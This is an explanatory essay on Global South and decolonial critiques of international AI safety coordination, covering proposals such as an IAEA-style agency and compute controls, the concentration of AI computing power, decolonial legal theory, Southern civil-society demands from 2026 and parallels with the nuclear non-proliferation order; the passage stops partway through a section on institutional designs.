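# Global South and decolonial critiques of international AI safety coordination

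## What is being proposed, and who objects?

International coordination on AI safety is the effort by governments, and lately AI companies, to agree on common rules for systems that could do serious harm across borders. The main proposals are an inspection agency, a shared laboratory, regular summits, limits on computing power and a slower pace of development. Critics in and from the Global South fear that such arrangements would become a closed club whose members write the rules and share the gains while everyone else bears the restrictions. "Global South" is a political label for the formerly colonised or lower-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific. These countries differ widely in resources and interests, and their governments do not hold a single position on AI.

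By September 2026 the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, were themselves asking for rules. On 23 September France convened what the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes as the Security Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, asked for a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, stronger verification and international reporting of serious incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, told the Council that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who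 co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, went further and called for licensing frontier AI, as Stanciuc reported in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026).

At the same session, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, said developing countries should not be "mere recipients of standards and norms that they did not adequately participate in shaping". The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026) records similar complaints from the General Assembly, where 128 delegations raised AI, up from five delegations four years earlier. John Briceño, prime minister of Belize, warned of dependence on "technologies and rules designed elsewhere", but he also said that well-governed AI could widen access to knowledge and improve public services. Neither speaker rejected rules,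 but both objected to rules made largely without developing countries.

The US government, which has the most power over the frontier companies, wanted no such rules. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The day before, President Trump had said that the United States led China and everyone else in AI and would "keep it that way". Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* quotes that remark alongside his rejection of any "globalist scheme". A leading country can keep its position by refusing to sign a treaty, which complicates the usual picture of treaties as a way for leaders to shut others out.

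### Five kinds of proposal

The proposal for an inspection agency has the longest history. In spring 2023 Altman and his OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for "superintelligence efforts", and António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, soon supported the idea. The IAEA checks that states keep their nuclear commitments; an AI counterpart would do the same for the most capable models. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which recounts these origins, found that within a year the search for any single institution had faded. Calls for inspection continued, including Amodei's request for verification and Guterres's call in 2026 for "credible and independent oversight", which The Journal's *‘We will slow down as much as necessary’* reports. Critics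 focus on the nuclear model because the treaty behind it allows five states to have nuclear weapons and forbids the other parties from having them.

Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, favoured something closer to CERN, the particle physics laboratory in Geneva that a group of states runs jointly. A CERN for AI would pool computing power so that companies, universities and governments could do safety research together. In *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, Nabil stresses that the two models have little in common, since one polices other people's work and the other does its own. He also suggests that a shared laboratory might function better as a project of "like-minded and technologically advanced countries" than as a UN body. That may be more efficient, but it would also come close to being a closed club.

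Britain hosted the first AI safety summit in November 2023, where twenty-eight nations agreed to commission an expert report on the state of the science. South Korea and France hosted the next two. All three produced only non-binding pledges, according to a September 2025 Associated Press report carried in WSOC-TV's *AI's double-edged sword*. Summits are quick to arrange because a host can invite whom it likes, but this also means many states never attend. UN DESA's *UN Opens Historic Debate on Global AI Governance* cites a 2024 UN report which found that 118 countries belonged to no major AI governance initiative and only seven, all developed, belonged to every one. That count predates the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which held its first session in Geneva in July 2026. According to Brookings, that session was the first international AI forum to seat all 193 member states together.

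Compute controls have two sources, one academic and one military. "Compute" means the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI, and the amount of calculation they perform. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, sets out the academic case, drawing largely on 2024 work by Sastry and colleagues. Officials can see, measure and withhold chips far more easily than data or algorithms, so a regulator could use data centres to record who is training what, verify that the system and its developer meet the standard, and refuse the job if they do not. The military source is the United States' restrictions on exports of advanced chips to China, in place since 2022. They were meant to contain a rival's progress and had little to do with safety. Under either motive, a latecomer (a state or firm that does not yet build advanced AI but may wish to) would lose access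 to chips in the same way. Unlike the other proposals, export controls need no consent from the countries they affect.

The newest idea to reach governments is pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier development so that safeguards can catch up. Before the UN Security Council met, ABC News' *AI CEOs to brief UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) reported that Amodei and Altman had both called for it. Amodei told the Council that Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary", but added that managing the risks is "bigger than any one company", according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). The effect on latecomers depends on the form pacing takes. A ceiling on capability would hold back only those who had reached it, so others could keep advancing until they did too, while a limit on who may train large models would preserve the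 existing order.

Supporters of all five proposals argue that AI-enabled attacks and loss of control would spread across borders, and that without coordination the states with the weakest defences would suffer most. Bengio made the core of this argument to the Council when he described a threat that "none can contain alone".

### How few countries host the compute

The fear of gatekeeping, in which a few states or companies decide who else may develop or use a technology, is grounded in the uneven distribution of computing power. In October 2023 Lehdonvirta and colleagues took a census of the "cloud regions" (clusters of linked data centres) where the six largest American and Chinese providers rent out computing power. Thirty-nine countries hosted at least one region, and 30 hosted a region with graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. China and the United States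 together had 49 of the 101 GPU regions. Nvidia's H100, the best chip then on sale, was available in eight American regions, one Dutch region and nowhere else in the census. The researchers sorted countries into three groups: a "Compute North" with chips suited to training new models, a "Compute South" with older chips better suited to running existing models, and a "Compute Desert", which includes most countries and has no public cloud AI compute.

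Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu have since repeated the census with nine providers, three of them European. They found AI chips in 132 of 225 cloud regions, spread over 33 countries, 24 of which had hardware fit for training. ITPro's summary, *So much for data sovereignty*, lists 26 of these hubs in the United States, 22 in China and 27 in the European Union. Brazil was the only country in South America with any, and South Africa the only one in Africa. The earlier census had also found one GPU region each in Argentina, Chile and Peru, all running on a chip from 2017. The two counts evidently differ in more than their date, so the increase from 30 countries to 33 does not show that AI chips are slowly spreading.

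Counting regions also overstates the smaller hosts' share, because a site with a few old chips counts as much as a vast campus. Measured by performance, computing power is much more concentrated. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that in March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputing power and China about 15%, leaving about 10% for all other countries. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, reports the same shares for May 2025 and adds that Germany, Japan and France now play marginal roles. By this measure, most rich countries also have little AI supercomputing power.

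The most recent figures, from *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026), measure electrical capacity. The United States had 67% of the identifiable AI-oriented capacity in 2024. If companies build what they have publicly announced, it will have 73% in 2030, and ten countries will have 93%. China would have only 5% in 2030, far below its share of computing performance in 2025, so Chinese plans are probably under-reported and the American figure may be somewhat too high. It is still hard to dispute that capacity is becoming more concentrated in the United States, since the Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that the largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on compute clusters in a single year.

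The World Bank finds that low-income countries had less than 0.1% of the world's co-location capacity (data-centre space for rent, for AI or any other purpose) in June 2025. A cap on frontier training would take away these countries' option to do it later, but nothing they have now. It is unclear how much that option is worth to a country with unreliable electricity.

The location of compute is an imperfect guide to who controls it, however. The World Bank points out that compute trades easily across borders, and a developer in Nairobi can rent a machine in Virginia for as long as the supplier is willing. Countries can also depend on foreign companies to run data centres on their own soil. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, a review of 775 data-centre projects outside the United States, found that American companies operate 48% of them by investment value. If sovereignty requires a domestic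 operator as well as a domestic site, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries qualify in the later Oxford census, though that census leaves out small local providers.

*Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023) argued that developing countries could gain a say in AI governance by hosting important data centres. Many of these probably already met the 10 megawatts then thought sufficient to train the most capable models. The AI facilities in the 2030 projections average about 124 megawatts, so hosting may still bring influence, but it now takes a much larger facility.

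### Three objections that are often run together

Speakers at the UN tend to mix three complaints in a single speech. The complaints are worth separating because a concession that settles one may leave the others unresolved.

The development objection is that restrictions on AI would keep poor countries poor. *AI and the Global South* (Danish, 2026), a paper for the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, describes the danger as a dependent role in the AI economy, in which the South supplies data and cheap labour while the returns go elsewhere. Danish blames missing infrastructure, skills and policy for this, not safety rules, so the objection also has to show that controls would block the way out. Whether they would depends on where the gains from AI come from. The International Monetary Fund thinks that AI could add about 4% to Sub-Saharan Africa's economy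 over a decade in the right conditions, according to The Straits Times. Limiting who can train the largest models does little economic harm if most of that gain comes from using models in farming, clinics and offices and access stays open and affordable, but it does a great deal if the lasting profits go to those who build the models.

According to the sovereignty objection, each state must make its own choices about AI, even if outsiders would not call them safe or profitable. Danish leans this way too when he recommends that countries fit their regulation to national needs and capacities. Trump and Kratsios made the same argument in New York on behalf of the United States, which has most of the world's AI compute. For the United States, the argument protects a lead, while latecomers use it to keep open the chance of catching up. If every state simply governed its own AI, that would satisfy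 the principle but leave the distribution of power as it is. This is one reason Wagner asked for a part in shaping common standards rather than exemption from them.

Decolonial critics go further and argue that the institutions themselves reproduce coloniality, the hierarchies of power, labour and knowledge that colonial rule set up and that have outlasted it. People who use the language of colonialism are not always making this objection. Hassan Sheikh Mohamud, the president of Somalia, warned the Security Council of "digital colonialism" in September 2025, but he proposed partnership with initiatives that would make AI a tool for collective advancement, which is closer to the development objection.

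A hypothetical treaty shows how the development, sovereignty and decolonial objections differ. Suppose it gave every low-income country free use of frontier models through American data centres, but no vote on the safety rules. That would meet much of the development objection and none of the sovereignty objection. Giving each state a vote would resolve most of both objections, unless the majority then voted for limits that hurt the poorest. A decolonial critic would still ask who decided which harms count as safety risks, who designed the tests, and who owns the machines on which everyone else depends. On this view, power has to change hands before the rules can be fair, and joining a process that others have already designed does not achieve that.

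## What is the decolonial argument?

The view that power has to change hands before rules can be fair depends on an account of what colonial rule left behind. That account takes its central term, "coloniality", from the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano (2007), whose *Coloniality and Modernity/Rationality* distinguishes it from colonialism. He used "colonialism" to mean formal political rule by European states, which has ended almost everywhere. Coloniality is the hierarchy that outlasted that rule, and he called it "still the most general form of domination in the world today".

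According to Quijano, European rulers established this hierarchy by classifying the people they conquered by race and assigning wage labour, serfdom and slavery to different races. They also suppressed local ways of producing and recording knowledge, took the knowledge that was useful to them in mining, farming and engineering, and later taught their own methods selectively to draw some of the colonised into colonial institutions. European culture became attractive because it gave access to power, and "development" came to mean reaching what Europeans already had.

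The theory implies that more aid or more seats would not settle the matter, because a country may be independent and have a growing economy and still judge itself by a standard that others wrote. Quijano claimed that coloniality has been the main framework for exploitation for 500 years, though not that it explains all exploitation.

### From colonial rule to algorithms

Mohamed, Png and Isaac brought this theory into AI research in *Decolonial AI* (2020). Two of the three worked at DeepMind, so the critique came partly from inside a leading AI company. They borrowed a distinction between the metropole, which holds power, and the periphery, which lives with the metropole's decisions, and suggested that technology corporations are now the metropole.

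They looked for three patterns. The first is "algorithmic oppression", in which automated systems extend existing subordination, as when predictive policing learns from discriminatory arrest records. The second is "algorithmic exploitation", in which industries profit from people with little protection. Their example is Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that tested its election tools in Nigeria in 2015 and Kenya in 2017, intending to use them later in American and British elections. It chose those countries partly because their data protection was weaker than Britain's.

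"Algorithmic dispossession", the concept that bears most directly on international rules, describes policies that concentrate assets or rights in a few hands and take them from everyone else. Mohamed and colleagues saw signs of it in the Osaka Track, a declaration on cross-border data flows from the 2019 G20 summit. India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign because they did not see their interests reflected in it. On this account, countries that write the first rules gain an advantage that countries joining later cannot easily undo, even when the rules apply to everyone.

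Png returned to the subject in *At the Tensions of South and North* (2022), when many international bodies were advertising "inclusive" AI governance. She responded with what development scholars call the paradox of participation, in which an organisation can include people in proportion to their numbers while the harms that brought them there continue. She argues that inclusion has a purpose only if it redistributes resources, control of the agenda and the power to decide. By that standard, a UN meeting attended by all 193 member states is only a first step.

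Png proposed three roles for Southern governments and civil society: challenging rules that exclude them, acting as experts on the harms they experience, and offering alternatives such as coalitions among Southern states. The second role demands the most of safety bodies, because a Kenyan data labeller or a community beside a cobalt mine would help define what counts as an AI risk instead of commenting on a list that engineers elsewhere drew up.

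### International law as part of the hierarchy

Png also drew on Third World Approaches to International Law (TWAIL), a network of legal scholars that formed in the 1990s. Anghie, Chimni and colleagues, in their *Introduction* to a research handbook on the movement, describe much of its work as diagnosis. A TWAIL scholar first asks who gains and who loses under a rule, then looks for the features of the law that produce that result. In an investment treaty, for example, both governments make the same promise to protect each other's investors, but if only one country has companies that invest abroad, the other gives up some freedom to regulate and gets little in return.

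According to Critical Legal Thinking's *TWAIL Coordinates* (2019), Antony Anghie and B. S. Chimni coined "TWAIL I" for the movement's first generation, the lawyers of the first post-colonial decades, and "TWAIL II" for the second, the scholars who have continued and revised their work. The movement was never hostile to international law as such. Some of the older lawyers served as international judges or campaigned for a New International Economic Order, which would have changed the terms of trade and investment in favour of poorer states.

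Effoduh and Mudeyi (2025) extend the diagnosis to AI in *TWAILing AI Governance*. They argue that the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and the European Union's AI Act reach African states already written, much as colonial legal codes once did. Older law further limits these states' choices. Investment treaties can deter a government from passing data protection rules that would cut a foreign company's profits, and intellectual property law keeps much of the technology under Northern control. An African government would therefore enter negotiations on an AI treaty with some of its options already closed.

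They propose control over national data as a principle of international law, closer cooperation among African states, and a UN treaty on AI that redistributes authority. They wrongly place the drafting of the OECD principles and the EU act in "Brussels, Washington, and Beijing", although China belongs to neither organisation. This error matters because their argument depends on China being one of the rule-writers, and neither set of rules shows that it is.

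### The argument in four steps

Quijano, Mohamed and colleagues and Png all wrote before the campaign for an AI inspection agency began in 2023, and Effoduh and Mudeyi concentrate on data, labour and existing regulation. A reader has to piece together the decolonial case against safety coordination from their work. It runs roughly like this:

1. Control of AI follows lines that colonial rule drew.
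2. Institutions reproduce the power of those who design them, unless the design redistributes that power.
3. Safety coordination restricts what others may build and leaves the ownership of chips, models and data where it is.
4. Safety coordination will therefore entrench the colonial hierarchy.

The conclusion follows well enough if the premises are true. The dispute is about those premises and about what would happen to the hierarchy without any coordination, which the argument leaves out.

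### How well does the colonial map fit?

The divide between former colonisers and former colonies is a poor guide to which countries lead in AI. The United States, the leading country, is itself a former colony, though the colonisers' descendants came to govern it. China, which European powers invaded but never ruled as a whole, has the second-largest share of the world's AI computing power. India and Singapore were British colonies, and Effoduh and Mudeyi present India's AI strategy and its joint funding with Singapore as models for other countries. Several Gulf monarchies that were once under British protection are building large data centres. Spain and Portugal, which began the conquest of the Americas, have only a small part in the AI industry.

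Quijano answered this objection before anyone raised it about AI. He counted Japan among the beneficiaries of the colonial order and stressed that the gains went mainly to ruling classes. He thought that after independence, Western imperialism worked more as an association between dominant groups in unequal countries than as an imposition from outside. A Gulf investment fund that buys American chips fits that description quite well. Png concedes that China blurs the line between North and South, and she counts excluded people inside rich countries as part of the South. Mohamed and colleagues had already warned that the language of metropole and periphery can reduce real lives to "the West and the rest".

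The theory also fits the evidence better at the bottom of the order. Mohamed and colleagues point out that many of the people who label data for AI companies live in former colonies, and cite economic research that ties present inequalities to past colonial activity.

But if the flexible version lets a Californian company, a Chinese one and a Gulf fund all count as metropoles, "colonial" comes to mean little more than "powerful", and the history no longer explains anything. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that colonial rule helped to make many countries poor, and that poor countries cannot buy much compute. That is enough to object to rules that would freeze the present distribution of compute, but it gives less guidance on who owes what to whom. Singapore, for example, could claim redress as a former colony, yet judged by its present wealth it should be among the states that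 pay.

### Do institutions keep the shape their founders gave them?

An institution's origin does not determine its effects. Britain and France helped found the United Nations while they still held large empires, and their former colonies then used it against colonial rule. Anghie and colleagues trace a line from the Bandung conference of 1955, where newly independent states set out a common position, to the Non-Aligned Movement and the recognition of self-determination as a binding norm. Png cites research concluding that the South's part in making global norms was not small and that historians have neglected it. The Egyptian jurist Georges Abi-Saab compared practising international law to working "behind enemy lines", which suggests that he expected to achieve something there.

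A critic can answer that the law changed where power had already changed, as the second premise predicts. The former colonies won legal independence, but self-determination followed decades of struggle outside international conferences. The New International Economic Order, which would have extended the changes to trade and ownership, largely failed.

The word "unless" can make the premise impossible to disprove. When an institution turns out well for poorer states, a defender can always say that power must have shifted. Png's three tests help because anyone can apply them before the results are known. For example, an AI agency that gave low-income states half the votes and no budget would redistribute decisions but not resources. If such agencies still produced good results for those states, that would be evidence against the premise.

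It also matters whether a country can refuse rules written by others. India, Indonesia and South Africa could stay out of the Osaka Track and keep their own data rules because the data they wanted to govern was within their reach. Staying out of a chip control regime, however, would not get them the chips. Countries therefore have more reason to be suspicious of compute controls than of summit declarations.

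### Whose power would redistribution increase?

Decolonial writers speak of peoples, but treaties give seats to governments, whose interests may differ from those of their people. In Kenya, the Nubian Rights Forum and the Kenya Human Rights Commission took the government to court over its national digital identity system, which they said violated constitutional rights to privacy, equality and non-discrimination. If an international AI body gave Kenya a larger vote, the ministry that built the system would probably cast that vote. Effoduh and Mudeyi acknowledge that surveillance technology in Africa and Asia can serve domestic elites as well as foreign powers.

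Png proposes including civil society and affected communities as well as states. The Global Digital Justice Forum, a coalition of Southern civil-society organisations, has a somewhat different position. In a submission on the UN's Global Digital Compact, it rejected the "equal footing" model, in which companies, governments and activists take part on the same terms, because it thought the model had entrenched corporate power. It wanted a recognised role for governments and a strong one for social movements.

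That is a reasonable division of labour, but it leaves open who decides when a government and its critics disagree. Civil-society networks have no electorate either. Anghie and colleagues, who are TWAIL scholars, distinguish their project from a claim to "represent" the Third World and admit that most of TWAIL's prominent scholarship comes from people trained or working in the North. These problems do not justify a process that leaves Southern states out.

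### What would coordination restrict, and compared with what?

The third premise's claim "restricts others" is accurate for export controls on chips, but much less accurate for inspection, licensing or slowing frontier development. Those measures would first restrict the few companies already at the frontier, most of them American or Chinese.

The claim about ownership is stronger. Inspectors, summits and caps on training would not transfer any chips or patents. Among the main proposals, only a shared laboratory could. Critics can add that a limit that applies equally to everyone is unequal in effect if some have already reached it. Indian officials once made this complaint about the nuclear order, which they called "nuclear apartheid". Critics can also object to the choice of harms. Safety institutes mostly test models for dangerous capabilities and misuse, whereas Png's list includes underpaid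 labelling work, mining and electronic waste. A safety regime could therefore meet all its own goals without addressing the harms on Png's list.

Still, the more likely alternative to coordination is no binding order at all, rather than the fair order with which these arguments compare it. The Trump administration's rejection of global governance suggests as much. AI has already become highly concentrated without a frontier safety treaty. *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026) cites an analysis by the research organisation RAND, which found that American language-model services received about 93% of visits to the main platforms in August 2025 and Chinese ones about 6%. Website visits are a rough measure because they miss models that people run on their own machines or use inside other software. But if a lead in AI makes it easier to extend that lead, a race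 without rules could widen the gap faster than a treaty would.

The critics' best reply is that companies can lose a market lead when a cheaper rival appears, whereas a treaty gives an advantage legal force and can be very hard to amend. Effoduh and Mudeyi's example of investment treaties is a fair warning, since governments signed them to attract capital and later found that they obstructed new regulation. As for the American refusal, a powerful state may well reject rules that bind it while keeping export controls that bind others. Neither decolonial theory nor its opponents can settle in advance whether a bad treaty or no treaty would concentrate power more, because that depends on details such as expiry dates, amendment procedures and who may leave.

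### The language of extinction

A separate objection concerns how people talk about AI risk, and it could hold even if every premise about institutions were false. In *Worlding beyond ‘the’ ‘end’ of ‘the world’*, Mitchell and Chaudhury (2020) examine popular and academic writing on human extinction, global catastrophic risks and ecological collapse, and ask whose world these writers mean when they warn that the world may end. They argue that these writers are concerned with securing "white futures" rather than the future in general, and contrast this with the more just futures that Black and Indigenous writers and other writers of colour have imagined. Much of the writing on AI and extinction belongs to the same genre.

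Part of the complaint is that this genre treats catastrophe as new. Quijano put the deaths that followed the conquest of the Aztec, Maya, Caribbean and Inca regions at about 65 million in less than 50 years. Estimates of the toll vary widely, but he was surely right that the conquest also destroyed societies and much of their means of recording what they knew. *The End of the World, for Whom?*, an essay on climate justice, describes activists of colour as having grown up out of "shattered post-apocalyptic worlds". To people with that history, a warning that civilisation might one day collapse can sound as if the collapse of their own societies did not count.

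The other part concerns "humanity", which such warnings present as a single party with a single interest. Mohamed and colleagues made a milder version of this point about the Asilomar principles, a set of AI guidelines from 2017. They agreed that autonomous weapons and the safety of artificial general intelligence were critical issues, but complained that the principles ignored whose values they expressed and the fact that security risks first affect conflict zones in developing countries.

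Neither part shows that the danger is small. A writer may care mostly about people like himself and still be right about a pathogen or an uncontrollable system, and surviving one catastrophe does not protect a country from another. If AI killed everyone, the poorest states would lose as much as the richest. Colonial history even gives some support to the people who worry, since in many cases one group's technical advantage led to disaster for another. Scholars of apocalyptic politics also disagree about whether it belongs to the powerful. *Apocalypse from Below* lists Mitchell and Chaudhury among the critics who think that such politics leads to authoritarian or discriminatory responses, but also points to theorists who have defended it over the past decade.

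The remaining objection is about authority. Even if an AI catastrophe would kill everyone, people may disagree about how likely it is, what they would give up to prevent it, and who should decide. A government in a country where many children die of treatable disease might accept a little more long-term risk for earlier access to medical AI, and its reasons would deserve a hearing. Appeals to "humanity" in an emergency make it easy to overlook such reasons.

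### What Southern civil society demanded in July 2026

On 3 July 2026, two Southern networks, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, published a *Joint statement* (2026) calling for a "South-led AI paradigm". They addressed it to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which held its first session three days later. The statement did not mention extinction. CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026) gives the Forum 45 member organisations and the Alliance 26. The networks said that AI development had "consolidated the neocolonial structures of development" and that a handful of American and Chinese corporations controlled over 90% of AI data-centre capacity. That figure is close to the combined American and Chinese share of AI supercomputing power in 2025. By naming China, the networks also avoided reducing the problem to Western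 domination of the South.

CIPESA (2026), an African digital policy organisation and a member of the Alliance, published the full text, which contains five demands:

- **An end to "AI extractivism".** The networks want developers to follow the precautionary principle and respect a global minimum standard for decent work, varied forms of knowledge and the environment.
- **Common but differentiated responsibilities.** This principle comes from climate diplomacy, where all states share a duty but those with more means and more responsibility for the problem carry more of it. Applied to AI, it would commit the international community to underwriting locally led infrastructure and models in the South.
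- **Corporate accountability.** The networks asked for a global moratorium on selling and using AI that poses a high risk to human rights, including remote biometric recognition, social scoring, spyware and AI-driven autonomous weapons. They also want states to adopt the proposed UN treaty on transnational corporations without delay.
- **Fairer data governance.** Rules on cross-border data flows should recognise "development sovereignty" and let communities control how others reuse their data.
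- **Public compute.** A "CERN for AI" would link research centres through a central hub and give researchers from developing countries access to computing power.

These demands would require a good deal of international coordination. A worldwide moratorium would need common definitions and some means of enforcement, and a public computing facility would need a treaty or something close to one. The Alliance had already asked for agreed "red lines", meaning uses of AI that no one should permit, in a submission summarised in CADE's *Global South Alliance calls for rights-based and inclusive UN AI governance process*. These critics want international rules, but they object to rules that leave corporate power alone.

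The networks did not mention loss of control or limits on training frontier models. The precautionary principle could support addressing both, and differentiated responsibilities would suggest that frontier companies should slow down first, but the networks drew neither conclusion. The Global South Alliance's *Priorities for the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) likewise stressed corporate accountability, labour protection and finance for building capacity. The South Centre, an intergovernmental body, took a similar starting point in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), which called AI "first and foremost a development issue" for the Global South and added that a handful of large economies cannot decide its governance alone.

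Some of the demands also conflict. A ban on remote biometric recognition would bind Southern governments that have bought such systems and regard them as a matter of national policy, while "development sovereignty" would seem to leave the choice to them. The networks put human rights first, as the Kenyan groups did in court, but some Southern governments would not. Both networks nonetheless kept working within the UN process after the Geneva meeting. On 31 July, they and three other coalitions issued recommendations for improving future sessions, which appear in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026).

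## Would an IAEA for AI repeat the two-tier nuclear order?

Supporters of an "IAEA for AI" usually have inspections in mind, while critics are often thinking of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which determines who gets inspected. Governments founded the IAEA in 1957 to promote civil nuclear power and keep it out of weapons programmes, and agreed on the NPT in 1968. An AI agency could in principle copy the inspections without the treaty's division between states that may have the weapon and states that may not. Whether it would avoid that division depends on who writes its standards, whom it inspects and what happens to a country that fails an inspection.

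### What each side promised in 1968

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), divides states by date. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualify: the United States, Russia (as heir to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China, which had tested its first bomb in October 1964. A country that first tests a bomb after that date counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state, however many it builds. Only an amendment could change this, and Article VIII gives a veto over amendments to each of the five and to every other party on the IAEA's Board of Governors at the time.

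The five promised not to hand over nuclear weapons or help others make them, and the other parties promised not to make or accept them. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge, with consideration for the needs of developing areas. Article VI requires every party to negotiate in good faith towards an early end to the arms race and towards disarmament, a duty that in practice falls mainly on the five.

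Some of these duties are easier to enforce than others. The original non-nuclear parties had to open talks with the IAEA on inspections within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force, and bring an agreement into effect within eighteen months of starting those talks. Article VI has no deadline, inspector or penalty. Article V offered non-nuclear states cheap nuclear explosions for civil purposes such as excavation, but the nuclear powers never supplied them.

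The states without nuclear weapons had one means of pressure, because the treaty's first term was only 25 years. At a 1995 conference, the parties could have renewed it for another fixed period and asked for progress on disarmament before renewing it again, but they extended it indefinitely.

### What the inspectors check and who oversees them

IAEA safeguards are essentially an audit of nuclear material, meant to detect diversion to weapons. Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty applies them to all the uranium, plutonium and similar material in a non-nuclear-weapon state's peaceful activities. The government declares what it has, and inspectors measure it, seal containers, install cameras and look for signs that any is missing. The article also requires safeguards to avoid hampering a country's economic or technological development. The treaty does not require the five nuclear-weapon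 states to accept safeguards, although each has voluntarily opened some civil sites to inspection.

The agency's 35-member Board of Governors follows a different rule. The outgoing board selects the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology and adds the leading state from any region that those ten leave out. The full membership elects the rest by region. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed a new body to certify how well countries regulate AI, and considered a similar rule for its board. Trager and colleagues point out that the reserved seats go to whichever states are most advanced at the time, so a country can gain one as its technology advances. India has long held such a seat although it never joined the NPT, and in 1977 the board gave apartheid South Africa's seat to Egypt.

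The nuclear order therefore has two kinds of rank, one fixed permanently by a date and one that can change. Critics of AI inspection mostly have the fixed kind in mind. The changeable kind is much less objectionable, though it still lets incumbents judge which countries count as advanced. An AI board chosen this way would certainly include the United States and China, and the regional rule might add Brazil and South Africa, which the latest Oxford census lists as the only hosts of AI chips in their regions.

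When the IAEA finds a violation, it can refer the case to the UN Security Council, where the five recognized nuclear-weapon states have permanent seats and vetoes. The agency also relies on powerful governments for some of its information. After the 1991 Gulf War revealed secret nuclear sites in Iraq, the agency began to consider material from national intelligence services, sometimes through private briefings to the director general. It kept its own capacity to check this material. But few countries have the satellites and agents to supply such leads, so their adversaries are more likely to come under suspicion than their friends.

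### "Nuclear apartheid" and the suppliers' club

India refused to sign the NPT and in 1974 exploded a device made with plutonium from a research reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Seven industrialised countries, the main exporters of nuclear technology, responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its members agree on what to sell and on what conditions. In 1992 they made IAEA inspection of all a non-nuclear state's nuclear activities a condition of major sales, whereas the NPT had required inspection only of the material connected with each sale. No treaty established the group, and a buyer country has no vote in it unless the existing members admit it.

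India tested five more nuclear devices in May 1998. Jaswant Singh, then a senior adviser to the Indian prime minister, defended the tests in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998), published in the American journal Foreign Affairs. His main complaint was the indefinite extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995. India could have lived with an undeclared capability as long as the inequality was temporary, he wrote, but the extension made five countries' arsenals permanently legitimate. He added that the treaty's defenders did not live by its logic, since North America, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Australia were all protected by someone's nuclear weapons, and only Africa and southern Asia were left out. He called these unequal standards of security "a sort of international nuclear apartheid" and asked why deterrence would not work for India if it worked for the West.

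That is a fair demand for consistency, and the nuclear powers have never answered it well. Singh's remedy is weaker, because he offered the world a choice between disarmament for all and equal security for all, but India had obtained the bomb for itself, and one of the essay's headings is "Join the Club". African governments had not asked to join, and two years earlier they had signed a treaty to keep the whole continent free of nuclear weapons.

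Some of the sharpest criticism came from South Asia. A writer in Himal Southasian mocked the idea of an "anti-imperialist" bomb and argued that India had been more secure in 1998 than ten years before, thanks to better relations with China, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka. The political scientist Shampa Biswas took the phrase "nuclear apartheid" more seriously in a 2001 article in the journal Alternatives, agreeing that it pointed to a real racial hierarchy in world politics, including the assumption that Western governments can be trusted with the bomb and others cannot. But she argued that India's Hindu nationalist government used the language of race to present the nation as a single victim, which hid its own exclusion of Muslims and other minorities. Her argument also applies to AI, because a government may be right that its people are excluded and still use that fact to win freedom for a military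 or surveillance programme they never asked for.

In 2008, at the urging of the United States, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule requiring full inspection. India agreed to open the civil reactors it listed to the IAEA and repeated its promise not to test, but it kept its weapons and stayed outside the NPT. It gained the civil nuclear trade that the treaty had offered other countries for giving up the bomb. The episode suggests that ranks in the nuclear order are less rigid than the treaty's text implies. But India was a large market that Washington wanted as a partner, and no general rule lets another country earn the same treatment.

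### Two designs for AI

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) divides the work of AI governance among four possible bodies. The team came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, and included Bengio. A Commission on Frontier AI would assess the science, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does in its field. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would write safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or build advanced systems for countries that the market serves badly, much as Gavi, a public-private partnership, buys vaccines. An AI Safety Project would resemble CERN.

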